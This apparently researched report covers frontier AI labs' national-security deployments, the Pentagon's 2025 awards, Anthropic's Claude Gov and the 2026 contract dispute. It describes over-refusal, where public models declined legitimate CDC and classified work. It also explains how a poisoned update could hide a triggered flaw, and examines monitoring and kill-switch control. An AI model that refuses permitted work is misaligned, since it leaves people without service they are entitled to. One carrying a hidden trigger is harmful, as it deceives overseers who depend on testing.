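# Governments as customers and partners of frontier AI labs: national security deployments and mutual dependence

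## How governments buy and run frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, are called frontier labs. Since 2024 they have supplied models to agencies that plan military operations, analyse intelligence, maintain nuclear weapons and run civilian services. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). A year later the US Department of Defense (here called the Pentagon) made agreements with all four labs. The department has used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025.

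Buying and selling frontier models makes governments and labs depend on each other. An agency arranges its work around a model it cannot build itself. A lab gains income, influence, and a customer with powers that no private customer has. Most of the large deployments, and most of the public records about them, are American.

### From the lab to an official's screen

Training the model gives the lab a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Any suitable set of servers with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some labs also train versions for government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its models for national security customers.

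The model must then run in data centres that the government has cleared for secret information. A lab without its own must work through a company that has them, either a cloud provider or an integrator, which is a firm that builds other companies' products into a working system for the customer. Anthropic described both arrangements when it announced its Pentagon award: Claude Gov runs on Amazon Web Services, and the data analytics company Palantir has built Claude into software that defence and intelligence staff use on classified networks. Claude spread widely inside the Pentagon because Palantir already had approval for classified operations, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), and this explains much of Anthropic's early lead.

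Finally, the agency connects the model to its own data and tools. Pentagon staff reach the models by two routes, according to a press release from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025). Combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office have a general-purpose workspace that the Army provides with software from the company Ask Sage. Other users reach the models through data platforms such as Advana and the Maven Smart System, where the models work directly on the platform's data, so an analyst there may never open a lab's own product.

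Replacing a model can therefore involve training and testing as well as copying a new file onto the servers. Anthropic promised the Pentagon prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models given further training on the Pentagon's own material. If Anthropic left, the Pentagon would keep the data but would have to repeat the tuning and testing on a rival's model.

### Network levels and control

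US classification has three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. For cloud services the Pentagon uses a separate scale of "impact levels". Akamai, a cloud company, gives the four steps in its glossary:

- Impact Level 2 covers information that the Pentagon has approved for public release.
- Impact Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Personnel files and export-controlled technical data are examples that Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026) gives.
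- Impact Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information and national security systems.
- Impact Level 6 covers classified information up to secret.

The Defense Information Systems Agency writes the security requirements behind this scale. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* explains that a cloud provider needs a provisional authorization before it can host Pentagon work. The ordinary federal cloud approval, "FedRAMP Moderate", counts only at Level 2, according to Knox Systems. Level 6 requires dedicated infrastructure at every physical site, which Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* says cannot count as a commercial cloud. Top-secret systems are above this scale. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that Microsoft's cloud service with OpenAI's models had approval for the highest classification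 level months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon award.

A lab's control over its model depends on where the model runs. When the lab runs an unclassified service itself, it can replace the model, look for misuse and cut off access. Anthropic cut off access in June 2026, when it disabled two models for all customers in response to a US export order. When a cloud company hosts the model for an agency's unclassified work, that company operates the servers, and the terms among the three parties determine what the lab can see or change.

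A classified network is a government computer network approved for secret information and kept apart from the public internet. Some are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so a supplier cannot reach its software remotely. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys its models, it has no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also said the Pentagon can test models before deployment. The claim was about classified military networks generally, so it covers both secret and top-secret systems.

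At a hearing in a parallel case, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model but argued that the company might manipulate future updates, S&P Global reported. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked both parties whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after it delivers them or their updates. Anthropic says the agency and its host control the off switch for a classified copy. The lab can still withhold the next version, and a model without updates keeps running but may no longer be a frontier model within months.

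### Contract, usage policy and law

The contract, the lab's usage policy and the law together determine what an official may do with a frontier model. The contract sets out what the lab must deliver and on what terms. The usage policy limits what customers may do with the model. The law binds the agency regardless of the contract or the policy.

The public knows more about these contracts than is usual for military software because the news outlet The Intercept sued for them. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, from the Pentagon's agreements with the four labs. Under all four agreements, the labs may receive test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and plans for future AI adoption. In return, they advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on the models they expect next, forecast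 those models' risks, and take part in tabletop exercises that simulate real-world scenarios. Under a February 2026 amendment, OpenAI also embeds engineers with the military, including at combatant commands. An agency that lost such a supplier would lose people and advice as well as software.

A contract can also govern how a model behaves. Labs train their models to refuse some requests, and a refusal restrains an official more directly than a written rule does. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording and the company rejected it, and a Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase appears in no active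 contract with OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check these accounts because the government blacked out the corresponding passage in the later agreement. Even if it was only a draft, the document is evidence that the Pentagon wanted to set by contract how often a model would refuse.

A lab can change its usage policies more easily than its contracts because it writes the policies alone. The Intercept notes that OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until 2024 and that Google dropped a comparable restriction the following year. Anthropic's policy prohibits using its models to incite violence or to develop or design weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A government can negotiate an "all lawful purposes" clause, which overrides such rules by letting it use a model for anything the law permits. The Pentagon's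 demand for that clause led to its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

The effect of such a clause depends largely on how much law exists. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. The main rule on autonomous weapons, Pentagon directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon can amend the directive on its own, though the Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days and explain the change. General law, including the Constitution and the law of war, still applies, but few rules address these models specifically.

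### The July 2025 awards

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon made four awards to frontier AI labs, each valued at $200 million. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists the first, to OpenAI. Its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the other three, to Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company named AIQ Phase LLC. A press release issued the same day by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) names xAI as the remaining lab, so AIQ Phase appears to be the entity through which xAI received its award.

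All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* defines this type as a flexible, legally binding instrument for funding research and prototypes, free of some of the regulations that govern traditional contracts. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, the most the Pentagon may spend under it. At the time of each award, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998, about one per cent of the ceiling. Across the four labs, the ceilings total $800 million and the initial commitments just under $8 million.

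HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the procurement database's entry for OpenAI's award, still listed total obligations of about $2.0 million when an official last modified it in March 2026. The end date had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and the potential value had risen by one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the entry for Anthropic, lists the same $2.0 million as of August 2025. Press accounts of the 2026 dispute, including Newsday's, nevertheless describe the Pentagon cancelling "a $200 million contract". That figure was the most Anthropic could have earned, about a hundred times the documented commitment.

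These records probably understate the labs' government business. The Pentagon later added deliverables to the agreements and redacted their descriptions. Other commands buy separately. U.S. Cyber Command, for example, made a one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and obligated the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. When an agency buys access to a model through Palantir or a cloud company, the payment may appear under that company's name.

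A prototype agreement can also be worth more to a lab than the money it provides, because if the lab performs well, the Pentagon may award it the larger production contract without a new competition. The June 2025 notice includes an example from outside AI, a sole-source contract worth up to $96 million that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton received for ships' wireless networks under the exception for follow-on production. An agency that skips the competition gives up a chance to compare suppliers.

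### Exit cost and lock-in

Exit cost is what one party loses, in money, time and capability, if the other ends the relationship. Lock-in occurs when exit costs are so high that a customer stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Exit cost, for each side, is the measure used in every case that follows. Theories of bargaining between states and labs differ on where mutual dependence leads, but applying any of them requires an estimate of these costs.

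An agency that changes suppliers must first move its data connections, tuned models and automated tasks. It must then retrain staff, particularly if the old lab's engineers and seminars taught them. The replacement also needs approval for both the network and the task. Approval takes less time if the new model already runs on an authorized cloud, but safe hosting does not establish that the model is reliable. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that testing and risk assessment normally take significantly longer than the timescales of the four 2025 awards. An agency that shortens this testing and assessment can switch suppliers faster, but has less assurance about the replacement.

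Finally, the agency loses capability during the changeover, and afterwards too if the replacement is weaker. There is little published evidence on the total cost of switching. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. The Congressional Research Service still lists the difficulty and cost of switching models among the questions Congress might ask.

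The revenue a lab loses directly is small. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue, an annual figure projected from current sales, at $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million evenly over two years, the yearly income would have been about 0.7 per cent of the February figure. According to Fortune (2026), the greater danger was how many other businesses would have to stop using Claude. Some military contractors stopped using Anthropic's models after the Pentagon acted against the company, while others waited to see how the conflict ended.

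Reputation is harder to value in dollars, and a break with the government can help or hurt it. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) treated all the money Anthropic had raised from investors as at risk, which is an upper limit on the loss, not a forecast. At the same time, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon.

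Working with the government also exposes a lab to powers that private customers lack. A private customer in a dispute with a supplier can stop buying and perhaps sue. The US government can also formally designate the supplier a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier's products from its systems or contracts on security grounds. And it can use export controls to restrict who may have access to a model. It used both powers against Anthropic within four months in 2026.

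## Claude Gov: models built for classified work

Anthropic entered classified work with its ordinary models and built special ones later. According to its June 2024 post *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the company offered Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on the marketplace that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs for US intelligence agencies and on GovCloud, the part of AWS set aside for government work.

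Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, claimed that Anthropic, which he heads, was the first to offer custom models for national security customers and the first on classified networks. The 2024 start is well supported. Judge Rita Lin listed it among the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided most of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in the company's favour. The claim to be first rests on Anthropic's word. OpenAI's models may have reached classified networks through Microsoft's approved cloud, but approval does not prove that anyone used them there, so Anthropic may still be right.

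The Palantir partnership that brought Claude into military software began in November 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*. Anthropic also needed its own clearance to support classified projects, and the Pentagon agency that vets contractors granted it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov on partners' platforms in March 2025, and Anthropic announced the models that June. Anthropic said that agencies at the highest level of national security had already deployed them and that only people working in classified environments could use them. A person familiar with the product told reporters that it could run in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. By September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told a House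 committee in *Questions for the Record* (2025) that the company had deployed Claude Gov across all 18 US intelligence agencies. He didn't say how many people used it, and the statement would be true even if each agency had only run a small trial.

Anthropic also offers a similarly named product, Claude for Government, which its *Public sector FAQs* lists as one way to process controlled unclassified information, alongside the cloud services Bedrock and Vertex. Judge Lin's order uses the name Claude Gov when describing an August 2025 agreement to supply all three branches of government. But Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to classified environments, so the agreement may have concerned Claude for Government instead.

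### The four stated differences

Anthropic's announcement lists four ways Claude Gov differs from the public models. It gives no test scores for any of them, does not name the public model Claude Gov derives from, and describes the method only as building on "direct feedback" from government customers. A lab can change a model's behavior by training it further, by rewriting the standing instructions the model receives before each request, or by changing the separate software that screens requests and answers. The explanations below are therefore informed guesses about which of these methods Anthropic used.

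**Fewer refusals with classified material.** Labs teach models to refuse by training them on example conversations and on ratings of their answers. A public model given a document marked secret may treat it as a leak and decline to summarise it, which is a fault if the user has clearance to read it. Anthropic may have reduced these refusals by training the model on examples in which the right response is to help, or by giving it standing instructions that say its users have clearance. The announcement does not give refusal rates before or after the change. It also does not specify whether the model is more willing to help only with documents marked secret, or also with subjects that public models avoid, such as weapons.

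Something similar happened in unclassified work in 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using a general commercial Claude model that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, according to an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The order does not include details of the fix, but the episode shows that safeguards meant for the public can get in the way of an agency's legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

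**Better understanding of intelligence and defence documents.** Military and intelligence reports use abbreviations, formats and grades of source reliability that are rare in ordinary text. Training on more of these documents would help, as would having experts correct the model's readings of them. Public manuals and declassified reports could supply much of the material. Using secret documents would have larger consequences, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data and the government would probably have to treat the weights themselves as secret. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which kind it used. It later promised prototypes tuned on Pentagon data, but that was part of the July 2025 award and is not evidence of how it trained the first Claude Gov models.

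**Stronger languages and dialects.** Developers usually improve a model's language skills by adding text in the target languages, training on translated sentence pairs, and having fluent speakers rate the answers. Anthropic does not name the languages, plausibly because a list would indicate which countries and groups the agencies watch most closely. Without the names, outsiders cannot compare Claude Gov with the public models in those languages.

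**Better interpretation of cybersecurity data.** Training for this would use network logs, malicious code and reports of past intrusions, with practice tasks in which the model must work out what an attacker did. Some of the improvement could also come from allowing the model to examine attacks in detail, which a public model may decline to do because the same knowledge would help someone carry out an attack. The announcement describes this ability as a tool for intelligence analysis and does not mention using it for attacks, although the Pentagon's usage policy later allowed that.

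A fifth difference, disclosed in court but not listed in Anthropic's announcement, is that Claude Gov has weaker live safeguards. Commercial Claude has software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything or alter the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Of the commercial model's three layers of protection, Claude Gov therefore keeps the training and the usage policy in modified form, but very little of the live safeguards.

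### Exceptions to the usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic itself judges whether the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. The first exceptions, in June 2024, allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons stayed in place.

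Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, gives the factors the company weighs before it grants an exception:

- how suitable the models are for the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic about the work
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- the degree of independent and democratic oversight

In classified work, Anthropic cannot monitor how an agency uses an installed model, so it depends on what the agency chooses to disclose.

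The help page is a poor guide to what the Pentagon could do. Judge Lin described a separate policy for the Pentagon's platform partners that, as of January 2026, was much more permissive.

| Use | Public help page, March 2026 | Pentagon policy, January 2026, as described in the court order |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Possible for selected agencies | Permitted |
| Intelligence collection | Not mentioned | Certain kinds permitted |
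| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations barred | Offensive operations permitted |
| Weapons | Design or use barred | Lethal autonomous warfare barred |
| Surveillance | Domestic surveillance barred | Mass surveillance of Americans barred |
| Disinformation and censorship | Barred | Not mentioned |

A member of the public who read the help page would not expect the Pentagon to have permission for offensive operations, because the page states that all other restrictions remain. However, the page offers foreign intelligence analysis only as an example, and Anthropic might argue that a lawful military cyber operation is not "malicious". Amodei was more open in February 2026, when he named cyber operations and operational planning among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

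Both the 2024 post and the 2026 help page limit the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in the scale Anthropic uses to match safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. The Claude Gov announcement does not give the models' level. Either they are at that level, or Anthropic made its agreement with the Pentagon outside the terms on its help page.

Throughout, Anthropic kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control. They became the subject of the 2026 contract dispute. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, states that the company never tested Claude for either use and lacks confidence that it would work reliably or safely in autonomous warfare.

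### What Anthropic can do after installation

The best public evidence on control comes from sworn declarations in the lawsuit by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic made its "kill switch" claim to the appeals court, he made the same claim and added that the company's staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify a model, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Judge Lin relied on a later, more detailed declaration about what the company can and cannot do.

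Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. The company cannot access the running copy or shut it down.

*Updates.* Anthropic cannot patch an existing model, so it updates Claude by training a new one that entirely replaces the old. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the Pentagon approves it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. An installed model does not change on its own. This addresses a concern that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, raised in a memo, that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The model's answers can still change if someone alters the instructions or documents that the surrounding software supplies, but the Pentagon and its contractors run that software.

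Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so its usage policy for the Pentagon is only a promise in a contract. If an officer used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic's own systems would not alert the company.

Information can still reach Anthropic through people. Its 2025 award provides for the two sides to exchange performance data and operational feedback. Michael said in a declaration that an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use. The episode suggests that the company learns something about operations from partners who are willing to talk.

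Ramasamy works for Anthropic, whose case he was supporting, so his word alone would not settle the matter, but the Pentagon operates the systems he described and was well placed to contradict him. At a hearing in March 2026, the government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model without the Pentagon's consent, and said that an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Five months later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not claim the audit had found any wrongdoing. Government lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's account of the testing in their argument. Michael swore on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but his declaration a week later discussed only updates.

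The government's remaining concern was a "poisoned" update. A lab can, in principle, train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, and then to give bad answers. Nobody can reliably find such a flaw by inspecting the weights, and testers will miss it if they never trigger it. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks it will be used for, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. That defeats the government's case in court, but it does not prove that testing would expose a carefully hidden flaw. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a replacement from another lab would pose the same technical problem.

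### "The same rigorous safety testing"

Anthropic says that Claude Gov underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as all its other models, but the announcement does not list the tests or publish any results. Even on identical tests, Claude Gov's results would almost certainly differ from those of the other models, because Anthropic changed it to refuse less. Testers who count refusals could score that change as a loss of safety or as an improvement, depending on whether they assume the user has clearance. To interpret the results, a reader would need to know which assumption Anthropic made and how many more requests the model accepts.

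The claim also covers only part of the product. The commercial service's safety depends partly on live safeguards that Claude Gov lacks, so a good result for the model alone is weak evidence of what happens when a user tries to misuse it. On classified networks, the agency has to monitor for misuse itself.

Several bodies with different powers and motives could check the claim, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers are the best placed. They run their own security tests and evaluations before each installation, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises these tests, so they are an outside check. Their main purpose, though, is to establish whether the model is secure and does the job, and a department that has complained about refusals has little reason to mark a model down for complying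 too readily.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing frontier models, would be a more detached examiner. Anthropic signed an agreement in August 2024 that lets CAISI test its models for dangerous capabilities before and after public release. Clark cited that agreement to Congress as evidence of the government's understanding of AI capabilities. But Claude Gov is not released publicly, and his description of the agreement does not make clear whether it covers such models. He also urged the government to widen access to classified computing for evaluations, which suggests that testers lacked the access they needed in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute tested the public Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and shared its results with its American counterpart, but results for a public model cannot be assumed to hold for one that Anthropic has retrained.

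Academics, journalists and rival labs have no access to Claude Gov, so they cannot test it. Clark acknowledged that Anthropic has less national security expertise than the government, so on some of the most sensitive questions the company may not know what a good test would look like. The claim of equal testing may well be accurate, but for now the public has to rely on the word of Anthropic, which sells the product, or the government, which does not publish its results.

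### Why customisation raises exit costs

Claude Gov is harder for an agency to replace than a general commercial model, because a replacement must match its quality and also read the agency's documents, handle its languages and accept its classified material without constant refusals. An agency that switched to a rival's ordinary model might repeat the CDC's experience on the first day, even if that model beat Claude on public benchmarks. The rival would need to make its own government version, which would require the kind of feedback from officials that Anthropic began collecting in 2024.

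Clark told Congress that agencies must reauthorize every new version of a model, which leaves them months behind the latest capabilities. A competitor's model would face the same delay. Clark asked Congress to let agencies approve "model families" instead of single versions, which would bring improvements sooner. The change would also favour whichever supplier already had an approved family, making that supplier harder to leave. And it could weaken the version-by-version testing that the Pentagon needs to catch a poisoned update.

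The government has some protection against a sudden break with Anthropic, because the installed copy would keep running. Since the classified version trails the public one by months, missing a single update would hurt the Pentagon less than a commercial customer. The loss would grow as the Pentagon's needs changed, such as when a crisis made a new language important. Only Anthropic could retrain Claude Gov for such needs, unless it had given the Pentagon or a contractor the right and the means to do so.

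Anthropic's costs come from building Claude Gov for so few buyers. Economists call this a relationship-specific investment, one that loses most of its value if a particular relationship ends. Anthropic's own rules limit Claude Gov to US national security customers working in classified environments, so the company cannot recover its spending by selling the models to banks or hospitals. The 18 months of vetting and the separate usage policy are also of little use elsewhere. Judge Lin's order gives no figure for the development cost. Some of the work, such as better language skills, could presumably improve the public models too.

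Anthropic would also lose feedback from officials about where its models fail on classified tasks. It cannot see those failures itself, and no commercial customer could describe them. A rival that took over the work would get that feedback instead, and each month of it would make it harder for Anthropic to return. Amodei nevertheless offered in February 2026 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and to keep Claude available for as long as the change required. The offer would make leaving considerably easier for the government without reducing Anthropic's losses.

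## The 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed giving more Pentagon staff access to Claude by adding it to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides had not agreed on those when Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026.

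### Where the clause came from

Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contract had "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". He set out to renegotiate with every lab. He blamed Biden administration officials for the early deals, although the Pentagon made its $200 million award to Anthropic six months into President Trump's second term.

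Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand department policy on 9 January 2026, more than six weeks before he gave Anthropic an ultimatum. His AI strategy, which Judge Lin's order quotes, required officials to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". Because the requirement applied to all suppliers, Michael had little room to grant one lab a permanent exception, though he kept trading drafts with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until March.

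On 21 February, Fortune (2026) reported that only xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own agreement within a week.

### The Maduro operation

In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, they used Claude in the operation, but its role is not public. Michael told Pirate Wires that a senior Anthropic executive later contacted Palantir, whose software contains Claude, to ask how the military had used it. He considered this an attempt to obtain classified information, and said Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disliked an operation. Anthropic called the account false and said it had raised no concerns with its partners outside routine technical discussions.

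The court record supports only part of Michael's version. Judge Lin's order notes that the record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the model's use. The company could not have switched off an installed copy, but it could have withheld the next model, so an official who heard about the inquiry had some reason to worry about future supply.

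The court's chronology dates the Pentagon's demand for the "all lawful purposes" clause to autumn 2025, months before the inquiry, so the inquiry cannot have prompted it, although the Congressional Research Service says it did. The inquiry may well have hardened the Pentagon's position, and Michael called it the "trigger point" in the talks.

### Mass domestic surveillance

Anthropic's argument about surveillance starts from the fact that much of it is legal. The government can buy location records, browsing histories and other commercial data about Americans, but until recently it could not employ enough people to read everything it collected. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) summarises an essay by Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, who argues that AI removes that limit. Amodei warned that a government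 could combine purchased data into a picture of the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He told Michael by email that existing law "was not written to address" this. An "all lawful purposes" clause would permit any such use that the law does not prohibit.

Anthropic also had a technical reason. According to Judge Lin's order, it believed Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst who asked about one foreign suspect could receive details about every American the suspect had met.

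Michael replied that the Pentagon is neither the FBI nor the Department of Homeland Security and has no interest in spying on Americans. He also found it odd for a company that trains its models on data scraped from the internet to object when the government analyses public data. But the Pentagon has done some of what Anthropic feared, on a small scale. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it had looked up Americans' movements in smartphone data it had bought, without seeking warrants, in five investigations over two and a half years.

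The two sides still disagreed about bulk data during the talks. Michael complained that Anthropic "didn’t want us to bulk-collect public information on people", SecurityWeek reported. The news aggregator Coinlive summarises an internal memo in which Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had proposed removing a clause on the bulk acquisition and analysis of data late in the negotiations. Coinlive is a weak source, but Michael's complaint is consistent with its account. The Pentagon could therefore deny wanting "mass surveillance" and still want to do things that Anthropic considered mass surveillance.

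### Fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei said they might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. In an email of 15 January, he told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. The company had never tested Claude in autonomous weapons, so it based its argument on the errors Claude makes in other uses and on how serious a mistake with a weapon could be.

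Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on such weapons, distinguishes systems by what the operator does, as the Congressional Research Service explains:

- An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention".
- A human-supervised autonomous system also selects its own targets, but an operator monitors it and can halt an attack.
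- A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires "human judgment" for all of them, which means a person must assess the place where the weapon will operate and decide to deploy it. That person must also determine that its use will comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. After that, the weapon may operate on its own.

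Suppose a commander establishes that only enemy tanks are in a valley, then launches a drone that finds and attacks them without further instructions. The directive would allow this if the weapon had passed the Pentagon's approval process, but Anthropic's policy would not let Claude choose the targets.

This difference may explain why Pentagon officials seemed to disagree. Sean Parnell, the chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Republic reported that Michael wanted greater autonomy for swarms of armed drones, underwater vehicles, and Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. Both positions could be sincere if Parnell meant weapons over which nobody exercises judgment at any stage. Anthropic's limit applied to weapons that choose their own targets, even if a commander had carefully decided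 to launch them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model in such a weapon, so the two sides were arguing about future uses.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's central argument is that a supplier able to forbid a lawful operation would have a power over national defence that the Constitution gives to public officials. Congress makes the laws that govern military force, and voters choose the president who commands it, but nobody elects the executives of an AI lab. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but denied that limiting two uses of one product took that power away.

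Michael also argued that nobody could list every exception in advance for a department of three million people. He told Pirate Wires that he had described to Anthropic a night attack on a base by hundreds of drones, too many for people to stop, and that the company had agreed to an exception for a laser defence that used AI. He said he then described a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond, and that Anthropic suggested officials could call the company each time they needed an exception, which he thought absurd.

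Anthropic called Michael's account of the missile exchange "patently false". *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company said it had offered a carve-out for missile defence. Michael repeated his version under oath and said that 20 people could confirm it. Judge Lin's order found no evidence that Anthropic sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Even if Anthropic's account is right, Michael still has a practical point. A carve-out for missile defence would cover the case he raised but not one neither side had foreseen, and nobody could renegotiate a contract in 90 seconds.

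Refusals are a separate problem. Anthropic limited military use both in its contracts and through safeguards in its models, according to Fortune (2026). An officer can ask a lawyer to interpret a contract, but has no quick way around a model that declines a request in combat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already run into refusals with the commercial version of Claude. The Pentagon could test a model on expected tasks before installing it, but wars produce unexpected ones. This is a good reason to want a model that refuses less, but a weaker reason for the "all lawful purposes" clause, because an installed model would refuse the same requests under a new contract until Anthropic trained a replacement.

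The Pentagon's reliance on Claude made all these concerns more serious. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported that defence leaders were alarmed when they realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. If several equally good models had already been installed on classified networks, Anthropic's terms would have been only an inconvenience, because the Pentagon could have used another lab's product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. If he could switch to one easily, Anthropic had no veto in practice, which would weaken the complaint that it did.

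Critics of the clause replied that the Pentagon was the side changing the terms. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language and noted that Anthropic was willing to continue under its existing contract or to end it and help with the transition. The Pentagon had used Claude for two years under restrictions at least as strict as the two that remained, and Anthropic says its government customers had only praised the model's performance. That history weakens the claim that the two limits were intolerable, but it does not address Michael's worry about weapons the Pentagon had yet to build.

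### Did the terms also bar battlefield management?

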